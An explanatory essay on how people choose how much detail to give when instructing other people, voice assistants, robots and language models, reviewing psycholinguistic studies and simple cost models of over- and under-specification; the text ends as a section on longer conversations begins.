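# How people adjust the detail of instructions to what they think a machine can understand

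## How speakers decide how much to say

People giving instructions choose how much detail to include partly by guessing what the listener can work out alone. Psychologists of language use the term "audience design" for the way speakers fit what they say to a listener's presumed knowledge and abilities, and have studied it between people since at least the early 1980s. People now make the same choice when they type a request to a language model, speak to a voice assistant or direct a robot.

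One popular claim is that people say too much to machines because they imagine a literal listener, which acts only on the words it receives. Another is that people say too little to language models because the models seem so capable that users trust them to fill in the rest. Testing either claim requires a standard for how much detail is enough and some knowledge of how people instruct each other, since a habit that people also show with human colleagues isn't evidence that they treat machines differently.

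Suppose a shop manager wants someone to pack a dozen wine glasses. The manager might word the job in any of these ways:

- To an experienced colleague: "Box up the wine glasses for Thursday's delivery."
- To someone in their first week: "Wrap each wine glass in two sheets of the paper under the bench, stand the glasses upright in the divided box, stuff the gaps so nothing rattles, and write 'fragile' on the lid."
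- To a simple robot arm: "Take the leftmost glass on shelf two. Hold it by the bowl. Roll it in two sheets of paper. Lower it, base first, into the first empty cell of the box. Repeat until the shelf is empty, then stop."

No wording of the job could be complete, so the manager ends each version where they expect the listener to carry on unaided. The colleague's version leaves out the paper, the box, the orientation and the label, which the colleague remembers from earlier deliveries. The newcomer's version leaves out what to do with a chipped glass, because the manager expects any adult to know that customers don't want one. The robot's version specifies the order of work and the point of contact, but not how hard to squeeze or what to do with a thirteenth glass when the box has twelve cells. It also leaves out the delivery and its date, which the colleague's version includes.

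### Enough, and no more

In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice gave the general rule its usual name, the maxim of quantity. As Engelhardt, Bailey and Ferreira (2006) explain in *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity*, speakers should give as much information as the listener needs to identify what they mean, and no more. Giving too little is called under-specification, and giving too much over-specification. If there is one apple on the table, "the apple" is enough, but if there are two, the speaker has to add something, such as "the apple on the towel".

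Do, Papafragou and Trueswell (2020) describe speakers as under pressure both to be informative enough and to use as little effort as possible, and as balancing these competing pressures by using a model of what the listener knows. A systematic review, *Direct and indirect linguistic measures of common ground in dialogue studies*, describes a principle of least collaborative effort, under which speakers try to minimize the total work for both themselves and the listener. A speaker who follows this principle will sometimes add a sentence to save the listener a long search.

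How much a speaker needs to say depends on common ground. The textbook chapter *Common ground* defines this as the sum of two people's mutual knowledge, beliefs and suppositions. Knowledge is mutual when both people have it and know that they share it. If the manager and the colleague have each read, separately, that the courier refuses boxes without a "fragile" label, the manager still can't safely leave it unsaid. Common ground can come from belonging to the same community, as when two nurses assume a shared vocabulary, or from joint experience, such as having packed last week's order together.

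Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, distinguish a speaker's belief about how knowledgeable a partner is from common ground, the knowledge the two share. The difference is easy to miss with people, because a colleague who knows the trade usually knows the particular shop too. A language model, however, may have extensive general knowledge of how to pack glass but no record of last week's order.

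### The picture of the listener

To judge what a listener can fill in, a speaker needs a partner model. *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues, 2023) defines this roughly as a person's beliefs about a dialogue partner's communicative ability, covering cognitive, empathetic and functional capabilities. These beliefs start from past experience, assumptions and stereotypes, and they change with the partner's behaviour.

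Doyle, Clark and Cowan (2021), in *What Do We See in Them*, describe that change as a step from a global partner model to a local one. The global model is a stereotype of a whole category, such as "computers take everything literally", and can be triggered by an accent, a voice or an appearance. The local model is a view of a particular partner, such as a robot that coped with "the other box" yesterday but put two glasses in one cell. Users don't always start with a low opinion of a machine. Drawing on earlier work, Doyle, Clark and Cowan suggest that human-like voices lead users to expect human-like ability, and that users revise their expectations once they see the system's limits.

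The same researchers also studied what these pictures contain. They had 21 people talk to a human, to Apple's assistant Siri and to Amazon's Alexa, and then list pairs of opposite words that described how the three differed. After adding pairs from existing questionnaires and discarding most of the pool, they asked 356 users of speech interfaces to rate their experiences on the remaining 51. The answers fell into three clusters: competence and dependability, human-likeness, and flexibility. The final questionnaire from Doyle and colleagues has 18 items, including "competent–incompetent" in the first cluster and "interpretive–literal" in the last.

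So people seem to distinguish being literal from being incompetent. A user could think a machine is highly able and still expect it to do exactly what the words say, so a rise in believed competence (how able the speaker thinks the listener is) would not necessarily shorten the instruction. The ratings are of voice assistants from around 2020, and people may see current language models quite differently.

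The questionnaire also addresses the risk of circular reasoning. Doyle and colleagues point out that researchers had mostly inferred partner models from how people talked. If longer instructions are the only evidence that a speaker thinks poorly of a machine, the low opinion cannot also explain the longer instructions.

### What people do with other people

Speakers adjust how much they say to the listener's expertise. In Isaacs and Clark's classic 1987 study, people described postcards of New York scenes to a partner. According to Wu and Cai's summary, speakers used bare place names once they believed the partner was a fellow New Yorker, and fuller descriptions otherwise. A name like "Rockefeller Center" identifies a postcard only for a listener who already knows what the place looks like.

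*Adjustment of speaker's referential expressions to an addressee's likely knowledge* lists studies in which speakers changed their wording for close friends, children and people with a foreign accent. It adds that this adjustment is imperfect because speakers sometimes use information that only they have.

Horton and Keysar (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground*, concluded that speakers first plan an utterance from their own viewpoint rather than the audience's, which this research calls "egocentric" planning, and then check the plan for violations of common ground. For example, a manager who can see two boxes might ask for "the bigger box" when the smaller one is hidden from the colleague. If Horton and Keysar are right, the check prevents this mistake, and a manager in a hurry should make it more often.

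Telling speakers to be careful may not help much. *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* reports two experiments in which speakers revealed private information even though their attention had been explicitly drawn to the listener's perspective and the task was easy enough to leave them attention to spare. Galati and Brennan (2010) contrast the egocentric account of planning with a rival view, in which information about the partner is one of several constraints on the plan from the start. The two views differ on timing and mechanism, but both are compatible with speakers adjusting to their partners some of the time.

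Given the egocentric findings, a short instruction to a machine may not mean that the user thinks the machine is capable. A user who gives a language model too little detail may have overestimated it, or may just as easily have forgotten that it cannot see the spreadsheet open in another window. The missing detail looks the same in both cases.

Speakers also give more detail than necessary, even to listeners they have no reason to doubt. Engelhardt and colleagues had ten undergraduates give instructions to a confederate, who posed as another participant but worked for the experimenters. Each student sat across a table from the confederate and told them how to move real objects, such as an apple lying on a towel. When the display held two apples, students added a phrase to identify the right one, such as "on the towel", in 98% of instructions. When it held only one apple, they still added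 the phrase 30% of the time.

Ten speakers is a small sample, but Engelhardt and colleagues cite a 1982 study by Deutsch and Pechmann in which speakers also gave redundant descriptions, on over a quarter of trials. The ten students had also heard beforehand that the other person's objects might be arranged differently, which may have made an extra phrase seem prudent.

In a second experiment, people rated recorded instructions from 1 to 5, and over-description hardly bothered them. In a follow-up that fixed a flaw in the wording of the short versions, concise instructions averaged 4.69 and 4.64 and over-described ones averaged 4.41 and 4.21, but the difference was not statistically significant. When listeners heard over-descriptions, however, they looked around the display in ways that Engelhardt and colleagues interpreted as signs of momentary confusion. This suggests that an instruction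 can briefly confuse listeners even if they later rate it as acceptable.

This habit is the baseline for every comparison with machines. If people ask a robot for "the blue cup" when there is only one cup, researchers can't attribute the extra word to the listener being a robot until they have measured how often people use it with a competent adult. The baseline has to come from the same task and preferably the same language. Spanish speakers, whose colour words follow the noun, add redundant ones less often than English speakers do.

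Why people add the words is less clear. *Over-specification of Small Cardinalities in Referential Communication* contrasts two explanations. In the speaker-oriented one, people say whatever comes to mind because that takes less thought than working out which properties matter. The hearer-oriented explanation is that they add the words to help the listener. In a related study, *Over-specification of small, borderline cardinalities and color in referential communication*, some participants described the layout of the shapes as well as their number and colour. They told the experimenters that describing everything was easier for them and that they felt obliged to do it. To the extent that people add detail because it is easier, the detail is little evidence of what they think of the listener.

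### Two yardsticks for "too much" and "too little"

Engelhardt and colleagues counted a phrase as unnecessary if "the apple" alone picked out one object. Their standard depends on the task and requires the least information that leaves only one possible object or action. A standard could instead depend on the listener and require whatever this particular listener needs to do the job, given what it really knows and can do.

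*When more is more* gives an everyday example. A friend hands over the car keys and says "it's the green Mazda". If the car park holds only one car, neither word is needed to identify it. If it holds two hundred cars and only one is a Mazda, "green" is still not needed to identify the car, but it lets the searcher skip most of the rows.

In *Brown Bear, Brown Bear, What Do You See*, Taliaferro and Schulz (2026) asked 240 English-speaking adults to complete the phrase "Show me the ___" for a partner pictured as either a three-year-old or an adult. Every shape was different, so colour words were never necessary, but speakers used more of them for the child. A larger analysis of 720 speakers, which allowed for differences between individuals, found the same. When all the shapes were one colour, so that naming it could not speed up the search, the difference between child and adult disappeared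 among 120 speakers. That fits the idea that people add words to help a slow searcher and do not simply say more to children. The last result is a null from a much smaller group, so it is weaker evidence than the main effect.

Whether a redundant word helps or hurts comprehension also depends on the scene. Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives*, argues that a well-known claim that extra words impair comprehension was based on displays of only two figures, where an extra word could hardly shorten the listener's search.

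The yardsticks can also disagree in the opposite direction. "Box up the wine glasses" is under-specified by the task yardstick, because putting the glasses loose in a carton would satisfy the instruction, but it is exactly enough for the experienced colleague. The robot's version is far too detailed for that colleague, and may still not be detailed enough for a robot that cannot tell a wine glass from a jam jar. A claim that people "over-specify" for machines therefore means little without a stated yardstick.

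Word counts alone do not show whether a speaker said the right amount, by either standard. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating beliefs in conversation*, had pairs of people refer to the same abstract figures repeatedly. One pair needed 54 words and six turns to settle on a figure the first time, 11 words on the third trial and four on the sixth. The four-word version worked only after the pair had built up common ground, so it would be odd to call the first description fifty words too long. Conversely, in Taliaferro and Schulz's work, the same added word could help in a mixed display but not in a single-colour one. They also note that adults talking to children generally use fewer words and more repetition, so a less able listener does not always get a longer message. Comparisons therefore have to look at which facts an instruction contains and which of those facts the listener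 lacked.

### Separating belief from behaviour

Suppose a researcher finds that people give longer instructions to a real robot than to a real person. The speakers may have expected little of robots from the start, or they may have reacted sensibly after the robot paused, misheard them and picked up the wrong glass.

A Wizard of Oz study can separate the effect of a speaker's beliefs about a machine from the effect of the machine's behavior. Participants think they are dealing with a machine, but a hidden person controls it, so the researcher can decide how the "machine" behaves without building it. A controller who improvises might be more forgiving in one condition than in another, so the stronger design uses a script that gives the same replies under different labels. If the instructions still differ, the difference comes from the label and what it leads speakers to believe. A program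 can follow the script as well as a person can. In one study that Wu and Cai describe, a start-up screen presented the computer partner as either a basic or an advanced system, and the two behaved identically. Taliaferro and Schulz went further and used no listener at all; they showed participants a photograph and promised to play the recordings later.

A fixed script gives researchers this control, but it leaves little room for the questions and corrections that helped the pair in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's study get from 54 words to four. If a partner introduced as basic never makes a mistake, the speaker also has more and more reason to doubt the label, so its effect may fade over a session. Some participants may never have believed it. A scripted partner also has no real ability that researchers could measure, so such an experiment can show that people say more to a listener they think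 is limited, but not whether they say more than the listener needs. To find that out, researchers need a working machine and a record of what it gets right without the extra words.

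## Why believed competence can lengthen or shorten an instruction

People may say more or less to a listener they think less able, depending on which ability they doubt. The popular claim about literal machines assumes that they will say more, which makes sense if they doubt that the listener can fill gaps. But they may have reason to say less if they doubt that the listener will hear the words correctly or can do anything useful with them.

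A short calculation with made-up numbers illustrates the difference. It is useful even if speakers don't do any arithmetic themselves.

### Whether to mention a detail

Suppose the shop manager is deciding whether to tell someone to stand the wine glasses upright. Let c be the chance, as the manager sees it, that the listener will do this unprompted. Let L be the loss if the listener doesn't, and k the cost of saying it, both in minutes of the manager's time. Leaving the detail out loses (1 − c) × L minutes on average, so the manager should mention it when

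(1 − c) × L > k

If a badly packed box takes 20 minutes to redo and the extra words take one minute, L is 20 and k is 1. At c = 0.8, leaving out the detail wastes four minutes on average, so the manager should include it. At c = 0.99, the average loss is only 12 seconds, so the manager should leave the detail out. The two options take the same time on average at c = 0.95.

The break-even point is 1 − k/L, so it depends on the detail as well as on the listener. If redoing the box took two minutes, the manager could drop the detail once c passed 0.5. If a mistake took 200 minutes to fix, they should keep mentioning the detail until c reached 0.995. A manager whose opinion of a colleague never changes could therefore sensibly spell out where the "fragile" label goes and say nothing about which shelf to start from. Answering a question takes seconds, so a listener that asks when unsure also lowers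 L, and speakers can say less to it even if it is no better at guessing.

The manager's estimate can be wrong. If they put a robot's chance at 0.7 when it is really 0.99, they over-specify for its real ability, spending a minute on words that save 12 seconds on average. If they put the chance at 0.99 when it is really 0.7, they under-specify, saving a minute but losing six on average. Some wrong estimates do no harm. A manager who puts the chance at 0.5 when it is really 0.9 still mentions the detail, as they should.

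An unnecessary detail wastes at most k, here one minute, while omitting a necessary one can lose the speaker up to L − k, or 19 minutes. So a speaker who is unsure about a listener has good reason to say more. If a user is 90% sure that a new assistant always gets this right, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is a literal listener that never will, their c is 0.9. That is below the break-even point, so they should mention the detail even though it will probably turn out to be unnecessary. People who tell machines things the machines would have done anyway therefore don't necessarily underrate them.

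Researchers can measure how often a language model meets a requirement it wasn't given. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 requirements that developers might plausibly have for three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They gave three language models prompts that each stated half of the requirements for a job, then checked whether the outputs also met the other half. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. With L = 20 and k = 1, a developer could have left out all of the requirements in those cases.

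The figure varied a lot with the kind of detail. It was 70.7% for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations, such as warning travellers about the weather. The three models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models probably fill more gaps, since the stronger models in the study did better than the weakest.

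Among requirements that the researchers had taken from existing prompts, the figure was 65.2%, which suggests that developers often state what a model would do anyway. This is over-specification relative to the model's real ability, but it may also be an easy safeguard against changes in the model. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text unprompted between its May and August 2024 versions, so a developer's estimate of c could have been right in May and badly wrong by August.

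### Words that the listener may not hear

The rule so far assumes that the robot hears every word correctly. Suppose instead that it mishears one word in 20, at random, and that a single wrong word spoils the command. A five-word command then succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and a ten-word command about 60%.

This changes the decision about the glasses. The manager can give a five-word command and leave the orientation to the robot, or give a ten-word command that includes it. Any failure wastes 20 minutes, and the five extra words take one minute. The short command succeeds with probability 0.77 × c and the long one with probability 0.60. Given the extra minute, the long command is worth giving only if c is below about 0.71. With perfect hearing, the threshold was 0.95. A manager who puts c at 0.8 should therefore mention the orientation to a robot that hears perfectly and omit it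 for one that hears badly.

The calculation depends on every word being essential. If a shelf holds only one square object, and it is also the only blue one, either word in "blue square" is enough to find it. The robot would miss both words only 0.25% of the time, compared with 5% for "square" alone. A redundant description can therefore protect against bad hearing, unless the misheard word points to something else, as when "red box" is heard as "bread box". So a speaker who doubts the listener's hearing has reason to use fewer essential words, but might sensibly repeat the most important ones.

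For typed requests to a language model, this kind of competence hardly matters, because the words arrive as the user typed them.

### Detail that the listener cannot use

A listener might receive every word correctly and still do no better for it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, offer a formula that helps with this case. In it, the quality of the output is

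Q = 1 − exp(−θsx)

where x is the effort a user spends on writing and refining the prompt, s is the user's skill at prompting, and θ is the AI model's capacity to turn prompts into good output. Both s and θ lie between 0 and 1. Quality starts at zero, rises with effort and levels off towards 1. Each unit of effort costs k, so the user wants to make 1 − exp(−θsx) − kx as large as possible.

A little more effort adds quality at the rate θs × exp(−θsx) and adds cost at the rate k. The user should stop when the two rates are equal, which happens when exp(−θsx) = k/(θs). Taking logarithms gives the best level of effort:

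x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

If θs is no greater than k, even the first bit of effort costs more than it brings, and the best effort is zero.

It would be easy to assume from this that a better AI model always deserves more effort. Jahani and colleagues write only that the best effort "may change" as capacity rises. The direction comes from the derivative:

dx*/dθ = (1 − ln(θs/k)) / (θ²s)

The best effort rises with θ only while θs is below e × k (e ≈ 2.718). With k = 0.1 and s = 1, it is about 2.7 at θ = 0.15, peaks at about 3.7 near θ = 0.27, and falls to 2.3 at θ = 1. Most of the detail is wasted on a weak model. With a middling model, each addition visibly improves the result. A strong model gets close to perfect with so little help that adding more isn't worth the effort.

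Jahani and colleagues use the formula to split the gain from an upgrade into the effect of running the old prompt on the better model and the effect of the user changing the prompt. With the same k and s, an upgrade from θ = 0.15 to 0.27 raises quality from 0.33 to 0.63, and about two-fifths of that gain comes from the user's extra effort. An upgrade from 0.5 to 1 raises quality from 0.80 to 0.90. Quality would have reached 0.96 if the user had kept up the old level of effort, but the user is better off overall doing less work and accepting the 0.06 loss.

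Jahani and colleagues assume that k in the formula is close to zero, because users can so easily try another prompt. Under that assumption, the range where effort rises with capacity almost disappears. With k = 0.001 and full skill, it ends at θ = 0.0027, and beyond that a better model calls for less effort. This fits poorly with their own experiment, in which people using a stronger image generator wrote prompts about 24% longer. But word count is an imperfect measure of effort, and Jahani and colleagues describe the formula as illustrative and warn that its implications depend on its exact shape. I would therefore put little weight on where effort peaks and more on why it can peak.

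The formula also assumes that users know θ. If they don't, they will choose the effort that suits the capacity they imagine. If a model's real θ is 0.27, the best effort is 3.7, but a user who thinks θ is 0.15 will put in 2.7, and a user who thinks it is 1 will put in 2.3. Both put in too little, the first because more detail seems pointless and the second because it seems unnecessary. So even if people give language models too little detail, they may not be overestimating the models.

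In this formula, extra detail is at worst useless, but it can make real language models less accurate. Yang and colleagues varied the number of requirements in a prompt from one to 19 and found that accuracy on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as the list grew, especially in smaller models. Meeting unstated requirements and following stated ones are therefore separate abilities, and a model may meet many requirements unprompted but still miss some when the prompt lists them all. Yang and colleagues also tested software that, much like the mention-or-omit rule, states important requirements and leaves out those the model already meets. The two versions they tested improved accuracy by 4.8% on average, and the one that chose which requirements to state could also shorten prompts by 43%.

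*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) argues that past a certain level of capability, added structure can interfere with ways of reasoning that a model has already learned, so a good prompt for GPT-4o may be a poor one for its successor, GPT-5. The paper compares this to human experts, who often perform worse when made to follow step-by-step rules that help novices. But the argument is mainly about telling a model how to reason. A capable model still needs the facts of a task, such as the address for a delivery it is planning.

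### When thinking about the listener takes effort

To estimate c or θ, a speaker has to think about what the listener sees, knows and can do, and the egocentric errors described earlier suggest that people often do too little of this. In *The Division of Labor in Communication*, Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2021) give what they call a resource-rational account, in which people weigh the effort of this thinking against its benefits.

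In one example game, two people look at a grid of objects from opposite sides. Curtains hide some cells from the speaker, so the listener may see objects that the speaker can't. "The square" might be enough to identify an object from where the speaker sits, but a second square could be behind a curtain.

In the account, the speaker gives the listener's view a weight w between 0 and 1. At 0 the speaker considers only their own view, and at 1 they allow fully for hidden objects. The speaker chooses w to maximise the chance that the listener picks the right object, minus β × w, where β sets the penalty for taking the listener's view.

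If considering the partner's view takes no effort, the best weight to give it is 1. In a simulation with the penalty on effort, β, set to 0.2, the best weight was 0.36 for the speaker and 0.51 for the listener, who has to keep track of what the speaker can't see. When the penalty is high enough, the best weight drops to zero. The speaker's 0.36 is also the lowest weight at which the simulated speaker says "the blue square" instead of "the square". The speaker switches to "the blue checked square" at 0.72, but when β is 0.2, the added detail isn't worth the extra effort.

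The length of an instruction depends partly on how much weight the speaker thinks the listener gives to the speaker's view. If the listener always remembers what the speaker can't see, "the square" is enough, because the listener will ignore a square hidden from the speaker. A listener who never remembers will pick the hidden square half the time. The speaker therefore has reason to add a word describing the intended square only if they think the listener might forget.

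In the first of two experiments, 83 pairs of people played a version of this game online by text chat. The objects varied in shape, colour and texture, and on half the trials curtains hid two of the nine cells from the speaker. When the target was the only visible object of its shape, so that a word like "star" would have identified it, speakers wrote an average of 1.3 more words with the curtains than without. When there were no curtains but another visible object had the same shape, they added only 0.6 words. No hidden object ever shared the target's shape, so the extra words were over-specification, judged by what the task required. But the speakers couldn't know that, so it was reasonable to include them.

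The experiment supports the idea that speakers allow for what a listener might see, but it provides little evidence about how the effort of doing so affects them. Hawkins and colleagues estimated from the data that the weight speakers gave to the listener's perspective was about 1, the maximum. They suggest that the game was too easy for the effort to matter.

In the second experiment, 116 pairs played a harder game in a replication of a 2003 study by Keysar, Lin and Barr. The grid held everyday objects, and on critical trials a short name such as "the tape" fitted both an object that the two players could see and one that only the listener could see. Some speakers had to send the original study's scripted wording on these trials, while others wrote their own. Listeners tried to move the object hidden from the speaker on 51% of critical trials with the scripted wording, but on only 20% when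 speakers chose the words.

Speakers who wrote their own descriptions used about half a word more, on average, than the script. Independent judges found that these descriptions fitted the intended object much better than the hidden one, whereas the scripted wording fitted the hidden object at least as well as the intended one. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that listeners may have neglected the speaker's view partly because they expected speakers to be more specific than the script allowed.

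Errors also fell with experience, from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth. Hawkins and colleagues interpret this as listeners learning to put in more effort, but the evidence for that is weaker. They predicted that the gap between the scripted and unscripted groups would narrow, but found no sign that errors fell faster in one group than the other. Players also received feedback after each mistake, so ordinary practice could explain the decline.

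Neither experiment involved a machine or varied how able the partner seemed, but Hawkins and colleagues expect a partner's ability to matter. They suggest that an adult may take on more of the work with a child, or an expert with a novice. By the same logic, a user who thinks a machine is poor at working out what the user can see should think harder and say more. But if that takes too much effort, the user may give the same short, egocentric instruction whether the assistant is excellent or very poor.

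Hawkins and colleagues also note that recalculating the best weight each time would take more effort than it saved. They suggest that people may learn a general habit across many partners and make small adjustments to it. Since most people have formed such habits with other people, their first instructions to a machine may be much like those they would give a colleague.

### Predictions for each kind of competence

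The three kinds of competence predict different changes, both in the instruction and in how it should respond to new evidence about the listener.

| Ability in doubt | Expected instruction | Evidence that should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps | Longer, with the costliest omissions covered first | Seeing the listener supply an unstated detail should shorten it |
| Hearing each word | Shorter, perhaps with key words repeated | Seeing an accurate transcript should lengthen it |
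| Making use of detail | Short for a very weak listener, longest for a middling one, shorter again for a very strong one | Seeing an added detail improve a poor result should lengthen it |

A label such as "basic" or "advanced" could shift all three beliefs. A user who reads that a voice-controlled robot is basic has one reason to add "stand them upright" and another to keep the command to five words. If these reasons roughly cancel out, the average length of instructions will hardly change, even though the label has changed users' beliefs about the robot.

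## Describing things to a computer and to a person

Doubts about a machine may lengthen some instructions and shorten others, so experiments are needed to find out what people do on balance. Since at least the early 1990s, researchers have given people the same task with a partner introduced as either a computer or a person, and compared what the participants say. A script or a hidden person usually plays both partners, so the main difference is what participants are told about their partner.

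The results of these experiments conflict on whether people give computers more or less detail than they give other people. The differences are mostly small, and several experiments measured something other than detail.

### Three experiments with coloured shapes

In *Linguistic alignment of redundancy usage in human-human and human-computer interaction*, Dunn and Cai (2025) had people in the United Kingdom play a picture game online with a partner. Each screen showed four shapes that varied in size and colour. Participants alternated between clicking on a shape their partner described and typing a description of a shape for the partner to find. Each participant described 32 shapes. In half of the scenes, another figure had the same shape as the target, so "square" alone would have been ambiguous.

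The partner did not exist, and everyone received prewritten descriptions. Before these began, participants in the human condition watched a waiting screen for about 40 seconds, as if another player were joining, while those in the computer condition waited about seven seconds for a program to "load". In one version of the script, the partner's descriptions always included an unnecessary word, such as "small" in "small red heart" when the screen held only one red heart, and in the other they never did.

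Dunn and Cai measured over-specification by counting a description as redundant if it contained at least one word that wasn't needed to pick out the shape. In the first experiment, 39.6% of descriptions for the computer were redundant, compared with 30.1% for the human. A difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the "computer" or "human" label had no effect (p = .033).

In the second experiment, the partner described orange and green shapes in light and dark shades, while participants described red and blue shapes that were big or small, so they could no longer reuse an adjective they had just read. Participants' descriptions were redundant 39.5% of the time for the computer and 37.8% of the time for the human, a difference that narrowly missed the usual .05 cut-off (p = .055). In the third experiment, the partner spoke in a natural-sounding or robotic voice while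 participants still typed, and there was no reliable difference (p = .267).

The second result looks much weaker than the first in the raw percentages, but in the statistical model the estimated odds of a redundant description were about 1.6 times as high for the computer in the first experiment and 1.9 times as high in the second. Unlike simple averages, these estimates account for the partner's style and for differences between individuals, and the two can differ when groups are small and uneven. Dunn and Cai also planned their sample size around a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.

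The researchers conclude that people describe things to computers and to other people in broadly the same way, with a slight tendency to add more detail for computers. The researchers explain this tendency as speakers helping a listener they think is less able.

### Did people think the computer was less able?

That explanation holds only if participants had a lower opinion of the computer than of the human. After the game, they rated their partner's competence at the task on a seven-point scale. The human averaged 6.71 and the computer 6.56 in the first experiment, and 6.44 and 6.25 in the second. Neither difference was reliable. In the third experiment the computer scored reliably lower, at 6.16 against 6.64, but the label had its smallest effect on what people wrote in that experiment.

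Individual ratings give the explanation some support. In the third experiment, people who thought a concise partner more competent also used fewer redundant descriptions with it, but there was no such link when the partner was wordy. However, people gave their ratings after the game, so those who had kept their descriptions short and seen the game go smoothly might have rated the partner more highly for that reason.

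The ratings may also have missed the relevant belief. The game was easy and went smoothly for everyone, so most scores were close to the maximum. Dunn and Cai also asked only about competence at the game, so the ratings don't measure whether people thought their partner took words literally.

### Participants who didn't believe the set-up

Nineteen of the 114 people in the first experiment didn't believe what they had been told about their partner, and Dunn and Cai left them out of the main analysis. When they put them back in, the effect of the label was no longer significant. In the second experiment, including the people who hadn't believed what they were told made the effect significant.

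There are reasonable arguments both for removing people who doubted that their partner was human and for keeping them. Someone who has guessed that the "human" is a script cannot show how people talk to humans. But removing doubters undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because suspicious people may also write differently. The final computer and human groups had 52 and 41 people in the first experiment, 55 and 36 in the second, and 58 and 33 in the third. If the groups started out about equal, most of the people removed had been told that their partner was human, so those who remained in that condition were unusually trusting.

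The effect of the label therefore depends on a defensible choice about which participants to include, and that choice shifts the effect in a different direction each time. We would expect this pattern if the label had no effect, or an effect so small that a sample of about 90 people could barely detect it.

### A wordy partner gets wordy descriptions

Whether the partner gave redundant descriptions mattered far more than whether it was labeled a computer or a person. Across the three experiments, about 61% of people's descriptions were redundant when their partner's were redundant, and about 17% when their partner's were not. In the first experiment, the model's estimates imply that a redundant partner multiplied the odds of a redundant reply by about 9, while a computer label multiplied them by 1.6.

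This is a form of alignment, the tendency to reuse a conversation partner's words or style. The second experiment shows that people picked up the habit of adding a word rather than repeating particular adjectives, since the partner's adjectives never fitted the shapes that participants had to describe. Dunn and Cai think this is mostly automatic, because reading one redundant phrase makes it easier to produce another. They also consider that speakers may act more deliberately, inferring that a partner who mentions colour would like to hear about colour. In none of the experiments did Dunn and Cai find a reliable difference between how much people copied the computer and how much they copied the human, although people should have copied the computer more if they were mainly trying to help weak listeners.

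Copying seems to work differently when people choose names for objects. Wu and Cai cite 2011 experiments by Branigan and colleagues in which people reused a partner's name for an object more often when they thought the partner was a computer. Saying "coach" because the computer did helps in case it can't recognise "bus", but copying its habit of mentioning colour offers less protection against being misunderstood.

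A long description may reflect how the machine talks more than what the speaker thinks of it. Dunn and Cai suggest that a system could treat extra redundancy as a sign that the user doubts it has understood. Their own results make this risky, since a wordy system would get redundant replies even from users who are fully confident in it.

### Exactly enough for the computer

*Designing Referential Descriptions for Children, Young Adults, and Computers* (Bannon, Saryazdi and Chambers, 2020) reports an earlier experiment that is usually cited for the opposite result. In it, 24 university students in Canada gave spoken instructions for moving pictures around a screen. Each student spoke to three supposed listeners in turn: a six-year-old child, another student, and a computer with speech recognition. A hidden experimenter controlled all three. A green arrow meant that the listener had understood,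 and a red question mark appeared if the description fitted two pictures.

When the screen showed two dogs, "the Dalmatian" and "the spotted dog" each gave just enough detail to tell which dog was meant. "The spotted Dalmatian" gave too much and "the dog" too little. Students used descriptions with just enough detail more often with the computer than with the other student (p = .029).

Bannon and colleagues lean towards the conclusion that speakers over-specified less for the computer. They suggest that speakers may have used fewer adjectives because they doubted a computer could use them to find a picture, or may have kept their sentences short because they thought it would struggle to separate one word from the next.

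But the test grouped descriptions that had too much information with those that had too little, so the students might have given the computer fewer unnecessary words, left out a necessary word less often, or both. Bannon and colleagues also directly tested the use of modifiers such as "spotted". The only reliable difference they report between listeners is that the child received more modifiers than the student. Dunn and Cai nevertheless cite the experiment as showing that people use fewer adjectives for a computer.

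The scoring was also lenient because it counted "the Dalmatian" as just enough when only one dog was on the screen, although "the dog" would have been sufficient. Speakers who used more specific nouns for the computer because they assumed it had a large vocabulary would therefore not have been scored as over-specifying. Bannon and colleagues expected speakers to use more specific nouns for the computer, but they report a reliable difference in nouns only for the child, with whom speakers used more basic ones.

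The evidence is also thin. Each student gave only six relevant descriptions to each listener. Bannon and colleagues compared the student listener with each of the other two listeners on four outcomes, making eight comparisons. If these were independent and the listener had no effect, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of at least one p-value below .05. Bannon and colleagues excluded 13 other people who had suspected that nobody was in the next room, so the problem of doubters arises here as well.

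### The earlier results behind the disagreement

Bannon and colleagues knew that earlier findings were mixed. In *Referential collaboration with computers*, Maes, Marcelis and Verheyen (2007) asked people to help a distant partner solve a problem by identifying objects on a screen. The partner was supposedly either a human or a computer, and some partners gave feedback while others did not. People over-specified more for the human than for the computer, but only when the partner gave no feedback.

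People may rely on a stereotype when they know nothing else about their partner, and drop it once the partner starts to respond. If so, a label should matter most for the first request to an unfamiliar system, or for a request written in advance. But this doesn't explain the later results. In Bannon and colleagues' experiment, the partner confirmed every successful description with an arrow, and the kind of partner still made a difference.

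Bannon and colleagues also cite their own 2019 experiment (Saryazdi et al.), in which younger and older adults described objects for an imagined younger adult, an imagined older adult and a computer. Colour was the most common kind of modifier for all three. They take this as a hint that speakers see a machine's abilities as similar to a person's. The hint is weak because people could favour colour words for every listener and still use twice as many for one as for another. The pattern was similar in 2020, when colour made up 60% of the modifiers addressed to the computer, 49% to the student and 67% to the child.

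In a further study (2021), Saryazdi and colleagues used a social robot as the listener. Dunn and Cai cite it as evidence that people also give redundant descriptions to artificial listeners and attribute human-like perception and language to them. This supports the view that people describe things only slightly differently to machines and to humans, whichever direction the difference takes.

### Longer conversations

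Naming shapes is a narrow task, and people may adjust more when explaining something complicated. Amalberti, Carbonell and Falzon (1993), in *User representations of computer systems in human-computer speech interaction*, had 12 people ask a remote "travel agent" about flights in telephone-style conversations, over three sessions a week apart. Half thought the agent was a computer and half thought it was a person, but the same experimenter answered everyone.

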